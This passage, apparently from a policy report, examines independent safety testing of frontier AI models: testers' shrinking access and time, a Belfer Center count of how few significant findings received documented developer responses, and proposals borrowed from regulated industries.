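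The experts were more critical of outside testing. Almost no developer had a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their outside testers, and other developers said little about how free their testers were to publish. Only OpenAI disclosed when outside testing took place relative to its own use of a model, saying that testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". Other developers may also have used models widely in-house before outside testing was complete, without disclosing it.

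The main weakness of the Future of Life Institute's index is that it often can't distinguish a developer that does little from one that discloses little. The institute acknowledges this, and also that it has to assume official reports are true. The overall grades also give credit for some policy positions, including support for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Some of the index's criticism of developers is out of date. One expert complained that Anthropic had "no independent audit and minimal external footprint" four months before METR's team began work there.

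Chinese developers publish even less. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models released by nine companies between 2021 and September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 of them, and only nine had results by launch day. The companies may have run tests privately. The total averages about 95 models per company, so it must include many minor versions that few developers anywhere would document separately. The share with published results might be higher among flagship models, but the failing grades for Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai suggest that it would still be low.

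Reporting is also thin on subjects other than catastrophic risk. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examines 186 release reports from developers and 248 sources from outsiders for their coverage of subjects such as bias, privacy and labour. The developers' reporting was sparse, often superficial, and getting worse in some areas, including environmental impact.

### Testers describe a squeeze

In July 2026, testers told reporters that their working conditions were deteriorating. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some were getting only days with a new model before its release, down from weeks. Several testers often had to share a single connection to the model with a usage cap, which they reached before they could finish a large test.

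This evidence comes from interviews, and nobody has published figures on how testing time has changed. The people quoted also have an interest in better access and more funding. But their complaints fit what is known about individual tests. Apollo Research had three days to assess GPT-6 Astra. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, about half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose.

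Costs are rising too, partly because longer tests use more computing power. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark that would use serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal would have to buy information about each flaw for $50,000 to $100,000, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before any testing began. One frontier developer dismissed the concern and told Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet.

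Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, said the deadlines were short and access was limited because developers let testers in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," Chan said.

The timing of a test affects what a developer can do about the result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outsiders often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. If they find a serious problem then, the developer has to delay the launch, rush a fix or release the model anyway.

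### What happened to 1,120 findings

The largest study of what developers do with outsiders' findings is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and testing organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in these reports.

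Most findings did not need a response. The researchers kept only findings that were adverse, supported by evidence, and concerned an identifiable model or developer. The problem also had to be a credible safety hazard under developers' published safety frameworks. This test is sensible because a developer can less easily dismiss a finding as trivial when its own industry already counts that kind of problem as a hazard. The researchers then used further criteria, fixed in advance, to pick out the significant risks.

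| Stage | Number |
|---|---:|
| Reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer | 211 |
| Findings that met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Of these, findings with a specific and proportionate response on public record | 25 |
| Findings without one | 154 |

Eighty-six percent of the significant findings had no qualifying response from the developer. To qualify, a response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and the developer had to document it publicly and attribute it explicitly.

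Governments did little more than the developers had. The researchers found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, and only one case involved binding action. This is less surprising than the developers' record, because for much of the period few governments had binding rules for frontier models that a finding could trigger.

### Did developers ignore the other 154?

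The study counts a developer as not having responded if it fixes a problem quietly or announces the fix without crediting the tester, so a missing response does not show that the developer ignored the report. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards frequently mention outside testers only in general terms, with little about what they did. This practice would produce a high rate of missing responses even if developers acted on most of what testers told them.

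Suppose developers quietly dealt with a share *u* of the 154 findings. The share of significant findings that got a response would then be:

(25 + 154*u*) / 179

Developers responded to 14% of the findings if *u*, the share of undocumented findings they quietly dealt with, is zero, and to 57% if *u* is one half. They responded to most of the findings if *u* is above about 42%. Nobody outside the companies knows *u*, so 14% is best read as a minimum.

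The definition also excludes some reasonable responses. The changes OpenAI made to its gpt-oss tests on outsiders' advice probably would not count, because a better test is not a mitigation. A well-argued rebuttal would not count either, even if the tester had used a broken task or misjudged the model's behavior. Companies may also have had too little time to respond to some findings, since the newest were only about three months old when the study appeared.

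Other gaps make the developers look better than they should. The study counts a documented mitigation whether or not it works. For example, AISI could not check OpenAI's final repairs to GPT-5.5's safeguards. The study also covers only published findings, and developers can influence what gets published. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over publication because they were worried about trade secrets. However, publication terms could bias the result in either direction, because they might keep out of the count either an embarrassing problem or one that the developer fixed before launch.

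Casper and colleagues conclude that there is "limited public evidence" that developers respond consistently, in a way that outsiders can attribute and verify. This is a narrower claim than the 86% might suggest, and the study supports it well. The finding is about accountability, and it would still matter if developers had fixed all 154 problems in private, because customers and regulators cannot tell a private fix from no fix.

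### How OpenAI says it uses outside findings

Developers say that outside testing affects what they release. OpenAI describes three kinds of work that inform its decisions: tests that outsiders design and run, reviews of its own methods, and trials in which specialists try out a model on problems from their field. Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biologists and other specialists a version that would answer any request, so they did not need to attack its safeguards. They tried to carry out their own biological scenarios from start to finish, then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice.

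OpenAI included these scores in its overall assessment of both models and described them in the system cards. This is good evidence that it considers outside opinion before a launch, but weaker evidence that outside opinion can change the outcome. The clearest change OpenAI describes is to the gpt-oss tests, and it gives no example of delaying or cancelling a release because of an outsider's findings.

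### Comparison with drugs, energy and finance

A drug company normally can't sell a new medicine until a regulator approves it, but AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether outsiders may test a model before release and what to do about the results. The Belfer Center study compares AI testing organisations with the bodies that oversee food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends borrowing five formal mechanisms from them: access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. In practice, testers' access would not depend on the developer's goodwill. The developer would have to respond to serious findings and fix the problems, someone else would check the fixes, and the testers would return later.

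Nuclear power offers a precedent for better access, since on-site evaluation is common there, as Charnock and colleagues point out.

Developers' own rules fall well short of this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored them against 65 criteria, drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance, giving a median score of 18%. Anthropic's framework got 90% for sharing test results with the relevant people but 50% for having outsiders replicate them, because Anthropic promised to publish material and seek expert input but did not require anyone to repeat the tests.

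*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes how a duty to respond could work. The company that developed the model would document what it had done about a finding and why, and send this to the testers and to a separate body that oversees them. The testers would then retest the model as extensively as the problem warranted and check that the fix had not caused new problems. The company and the oversight body would get the full report. Businesses that use the model would learn how it performs in their own setting, but would not see the company's trade secrets.

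The comparison with other industries has limits, because a regulator would struggle to base a binding order on a measurement as uncertain as METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol. A duty to fix every reported problem would also force developers to act on testers' mistakes. A duty to reply would be easier to defend, because a developer could explain publicly why it disagreed, as OpenAI did with some of the advice on gpt-oss. The replies would also show which of the 154 findings developers had dealt with quietly, which they disputed and which they had ignored.
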